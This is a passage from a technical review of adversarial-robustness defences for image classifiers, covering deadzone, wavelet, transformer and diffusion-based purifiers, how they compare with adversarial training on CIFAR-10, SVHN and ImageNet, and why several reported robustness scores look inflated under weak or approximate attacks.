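The best competing defence in Yuan and He's PGD comparison kept 49.07% accuracy, and the best in their BPDA comparison, PGD adversarial training, kept 47%. For their own BPDA result, they combined their defence with additional adversarial training. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, their defence reached 94.00% accuracy on clean images and 76.67% under PGD with a budget of 12, compared with 46.90% for the best competing defence.

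They then removed parts of the defence and measured CIFAR-10 accuracy again:

| Version | FGSM | PGD | BPDA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 88.51 | 88.04 | 85.77 |
| Without the transform | 79.32 | 79.35 | 79.62 |
| Without the feedback loop | 77.12 | 78.46 | 19.37 |

Dropping the transform costs between 6 and 9 points. Yuan and He attribute this to energy compaction.

Without the feedback loop, the system still has the convolution, the DCT, the deadzone and a trained generative network, but BPDA makes it misclassify about four images in five. A deadzone on its own would probably do no better against the same attack, so it can't account for the 85.77%.

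The table doesn't show how much the deadzone contributes to the complete system either, because none of the versions removes the deadzone while keeping the feedback loop.

The effect of feedback looks stranger in a second table, where accuracy under BPDA was 19.40% with one round, 79.12% with two, 79.28% with three and 79.79% with four. The second pass through the same network added about 60 points, and the next two together added less than one. The second pass may have restored the image much better, but it may also have made BPDA's approximate gradients less accurate.

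*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It finds that BPDA works well against JPEG and simple filters, whose output stays close to their input, but much less well against purifiers that change the image more. Yuan and He don't specify which parts of their system BPDA replaced. A stronger test would differentiate through all the trained networks and use a stand-in only for the deadzone.

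The two tables are also hard to reconcile. Under FGSM, the defence with four rounds scores 78.31% in one table, and the complete defence scores 88.51% in the other. The extra adversarial training may account for some of the gap. If so, the transform may matter less than the ablation indicates, since 79.79% under BPDA with the transform is almost the same as 79.62% without it. Under PGD, however, two rounds with the transform gave 85.36%, six points more than the version without it.

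### Reasons to doubt the high scores

On CIFAR-10, the black-box attacks reduced accuracy more than the white-box attacks did, despite having less information. Perturbations from a separately trained ResNet-34 reduced accuracy to 79.09% with FGSM and 82.78% with PGD, compared with 88.51% and 88.61% in the white-box test. Black-box attacks that outperform white-box ones are a standard warning sign of masked gradients. A white-box attacker can also train a substitute network, so accuracy against a fully informed attacker can be at most 79.09%.

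The white-box PGD attack was also no stronger than one-step FGSM. Its baseline setting was 10 steps of one grey level each, which can move a pixel by at most 10 levels. The allowed range, from −8 to 8, is 16 levels wide, so a pixel that starts near one end can't reach the other. Yuan and He also ran longer attacks, which lowered accuracy significantly until it levelled off at about 50 steps, so the 88.61% is not their lowest PGD result.

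On SVHN, accuracy under FGSM was 94.10%, slightly higher than the 94.00% on clean images. Yuan and He suggest that the attack noise makes the successive estimates more diverse, which helps the reconstruction. It seems more likely that FGSM failed to find a harmful direction. PGD reduced accuracy to 76.67% at the same budget, so such directions exist.

They also report robustness to PGD at budgets of up to 0.3, or about 77 grey levels. At that budget, an attacker can turn every pixel between 51 and 204 the same mid-grey and bring all the others to within 51 levels of it. Many photographs would lose most of their content, so if a defence still does well at this budget, the attack probably didn't work properly.

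There seems to be no independent re-evaluation of this defence, so its reported robustness depends entirely on its designers' own attacks.

### Restorers that work on wavelet bands

Niu and colleagues found that deleting a single wavelet band from a perturbation barely helps, so they built a restorer that compresses every band. It turns the image into 32 feature maps and splits them with a wavelet transform. For the three detail bands, it reduces the 32 maps to about a sixth as many and then expands them again. For the coarse band, it lowers the resolution and then restores it. They trained it on only 400 ImageNet photographs and no attacked images.

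Their test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-152 and a budget of 8. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 78.9 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| JPEG | 75.1 | 22.3 | 27.1 |
| Adversarial training | 45.4 | 43.8 | 44.8 |
| Niu and colleagues | 70.0 | 37.3 | 53.7 |

Without compression of the coarse band, accuracy under PGD fell by 15.7 points, so the harmful part of the perturbation is not only in the fine detail.

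In an adaptive test with a budget of 4 and up to 100 PGD steps, accuracy was 58.7%, almost the same as the 59.0% in the ordinary test. But the attack was targeted, and causing a specific error is harder than causing any error, so the result doesn't establish how well the restorer resists an informed attacker who would accept any mistake.

Trans-Defense, by Pramanick and colleagues, also uses wavelets but leaves the choice of what to keep to a transformer. Its designers had seen most of the perturbation in the detail bands. They decided against deleting those bands, because classifiers use the same detail. Their network instead works at three scales:

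1. It splits the image into a coarse band and three detail bands.
2. One transformer block extracts features from the image, and another extracts features from the sum of the detail bands.
3. Cross-attention combines the two sets of features. For each coarse feature, it calculates how relevant each detail feature is and weights the detail accordingly.
4. The coarse band, which is half as wide and half as high, becomes the image for the next scale.

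A final layer merges the three scales into a restored image. Pramanick and colleagues trained this network to reproduce clean images, then froze it and retrained the classifier on restored versions of attacked images.

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, the complete system scored 84.06% under FGSM, 83.29% under PGD, 83.95% under MI-FGSM and 83.91% under BIM, another name for iterated FGSM. The tables give clean accuracy only for the undefended classifier, 92.11%, so they don't show how much the defence reduces accuracy on clean images.

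Pramanick and colleagues report no results from an adaptive test, BPDA or AutoAttack. An adaptive test would have been easy because the restorer contains no rounding or deadzone, so an attacker could run PGD through the restorer and the classifier together.

In an ablation that skipped retraining the classifier, Trans-Defense scored 71.71%, 74.81%, 68.75% and 73.25% on CIFAR-10. Each figure is exactly 10.00 points above the corresponding result for ordinary adversarial training in another table. On the two other datasets, six of the eight differences are also whole numbers. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so one of the tables may contain an error, and the benefit of retraining remains uncertain.

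### Diffusion purification

Most recent work on restoring attacked images uses diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. A purifier such as DiffPure starts from the attacked image x* and adds noise,

xₜ = √ᾱ · x* + √(1 − ᾱ) · z,

where z is Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. The model then removes the noise step by step. The hope is that it removes the perturbation as well.

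The amount of noise plays much the same role as δ. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu et al., 2025) uses 100 of a possible 1,000 noising steps, which makes ᾱ about 0.90. If pixels run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 grey levels relative to the image, both in each pixel and in each DCT coefficient. The strong edge from the earlier examples, with a main coefficient of 435, remains clearly visible. The weak edge, whose largest coefficient is 43, is mostly lost in the noise, and the model has to reconstruct it using what it learned from natural images.

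Unlike a deadzone, the noise also disturbs large coefficients. If an attacker lowers the strong edge's coefficient from 435 to 377, the change of 58 is only 1.3 times the noise's standard deviation. The attacker can no longer predict the coefficient's exact value, but it is still 58 too low on average.

Too much noise destroys image content, as too high a threshold does. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* lists DiffPure's results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4. Raising the noise level from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered clean accuracy from 73.96% to 72.85% and raised accuracy under PGD from 40.63% to 48.24%. At 0.4, clean accuracy fell to 61.71% and accuracy under PGD fell to 41.67%.

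### Treating frequencies separately

The same paper's method, FreqPure, tries to avoid this damage by keeping the low frequencies of the input. A Fourier coefficient has an amplitude, which gives the strength of a wave pattern, and a phase, which gives its position. At every denoising step, FreqPure takes the model's current estimate of the clean image and changes it in two ways:

- It replaces the low-frequency amplitudes with those of the attacked image.
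- It limits the low-frequency phases to a small range around those of the attacked image.

The model supplies all the high frequencies. FreqPure thus selects by frequency, where a deadzone selects by size.

On CIFAR-10, the amplitude step alone gave 89.07% clean accuracy and 77.35% under AutoAttack. Adding the phase step raised clean accuracy to 92.19% and left the AutoAttack result unchanged. The version with neither step scored 91.79% on clean images and 71.68% under AutoAttack.

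MANI-Pure adds a change to the noising stage. It divides the spectrum of the attacked image into bands and computes the average magnitude Mᵢ of each. It then gives weak bands more weight,

wᵢ = 1 / (Mᵢ^γ + ε₀),

where γ controls how strongly the weights differ and the small constant ε₀ prevents division by zero. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map W with one value per pixel, and the method multiplies the noise by this map. FreqPure then handles the denoising.

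Multiplying white noise by the map W makes some places in the image noisier than others but doesn't favour any frequency. White noise has uncorrelated pixels, so after the multiplication its expected power at every frequency is the same, the sum of W² over all pixels. To put more noise at the frequencies where the image is weak and the perturbation is relatively strong, as intended, the method would have to multiply the noise's Fourier coefficients by the weights.

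The measured benefit of the new noise is small. When Huang and colleagues used it without FreqPure, clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD each rose by 0.78 points, which is four of the 512 test images. FreqPure alone added about five points to both.

MANI-Pure scored highest with CLIP as the classifier, reaching 94.14% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 91.02% under PGD and 92.19% under AutoAttack. MANI-Pure claims first place on the RobustBench leaderboard based on these results. With a WideResNet-28-10, a common CIFAR-10 classifier, the same purifier scored only 61.32% under PGD and 78.69% under AutoAttack.

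The attacks on CLIP were probably too weak. PGD ran for only 10 steps and lowered plain DiffPure's score only from 86.52% to 85.55%. Huang and colleagues also used the standard version of AutoAttack, although FreqPure's designers recommend the randomised version for defences that add random noise.

### How the scores fell under better attacks

A diffusion purifier may run its network hundreds of times for one image, and an attacker needs to backpropagate through every run to get exact gradients. As *NADD* (2026) points out, this takes a lot of computation, so many evaluations have used approximations. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether attacks designed for adversarial training were the right test for purifiers.

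DiffPure's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the original DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but a later test using PGD with full gradients and EOT measured about 46.84%. *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% with its own full-gradient attack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that several studies found AutoAttack to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers.

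FreqPure's results vary just as widely. With a WideResNet-28-10, it scored 89.07% under BPDA with EOT, 77.35% under AutoAttack and 59.39% under 200-step PGD. Only the lowest figure is useful for judging the worst case. Yuan and He's 85.77% also came from BPDA, and nobody seems to have tested their system with a comparable PGD attack.

Much of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the purifier's random choices as well as its weights. It concluded that diffusion purifiers mainly evade the most effective attack directions and do little to remove the perturbation. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports that a 20-step BPDA attack without randomness reduced the accuracy of one diffusion purifier from 85.94% on clean images to 16.8%, and that of another from 88.38% to 4.98%.

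Like a deadzone, purifiers have trouble with smooth perturbations. The DiffBreak attack, by Kassis and colleagues, makes low-frequency changes and constrains them by visual similarity instead of a limit on each pixel's change. *TARO* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10 this attack reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy. *TARO*'s own purifier kept 90.10%, but nobody seems to have tested that figure independently. The comparison did not include FreqPure, which looks especially vulnerable because it copies the attacked image's low-frequency amplitudes into the result.

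The same kind of cleaning can weaken perturbations that people add to their own pictures to protect them from image generators. *Fragile by Design* (2025) and *I2V-DETACH* (2026) both use purification to test such protection.

### Comparison with adversarial training

FreqPure's designers list purifiers and adversarially trained networks side by side. All the results below are for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, and the MANI-Pure row comes from Huang and colleagues. Accuracy is in per cent:

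| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DiffPure | 90.07 | 63.60 | 56.84 |
| FreqPure | 92.19 | 77.35 | 59.39 |
| MANI-Pure | 92.57 | 78.69 | 61.32 |
| Adversarial training (2020, extra data) | 87.51 | 62.76 | 66.01 |
| Adversarial training (2021) | 88.54 | 63.38 | 65.93 |

AutoAttack is stronger than PGD against the adversarially trained networks, as its designers intended. But it leaves the purifiers with up to 18 points more accuracy than PGD does, a sign that it isn't working properly on them. Judged by the lower of the two accuracies, adversarial training beats all three purifiers, though it leads MANI-Pure by only one or two points. On clean images, the purifiers are about four points more accurate than adversarial training, except for DiffPure, whose advantage is smaller.

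The real gap under attack may be wider. The table gives DiffPure 56.84% under PGD, about ten points more than in the two full-gradient tests. The FreqPure paper computes gradients through an approximate version of the denoising process and acknowledges that accurate gradients remain a problem. MANI-Pure's result may come from a 10-step attack, while the FreqPure results repeated in the MANI-Pure paper come from a 200-step attack.

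A larger network removes the purifiers' advantage on clean images. With a WideResNet-70-16, FreqPure scored 92.52% on clean images and 62.50% under PGD. An adversarially trained network of the same size, with extra training data, scored 92.22% on clean images and 66.56% under AutoAttack, the stronger of the two attacks tested on it.

Purification looks better on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4, FreqPure reached 59.77% accuracy under PGD, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network in the table. However, those adversarially trained networks date from 2019 and 2020. The 30 ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* average 46.69% under AutoAttack at the same budget, though many use larger architectures.

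Independent checks are rare, but *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) re-ran two other purifiers on 256 ImageNet images. One scored 69.5, compared with a published 74.5, and the other scored 72.3, compared with 70.3. With so few images, the standard error is about 3 points, so both results are roughly consistent with the originals. However, reproducing a score doesn't show that the purifier would hold up against a stronger attack.

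MeanSparse, the most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench*, reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of Yuan and He's system, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is well above the purifiers' lowest PGD results. MeanSparse also uses a form of thresholding. It starts from an adversarially trained network and suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their averages.
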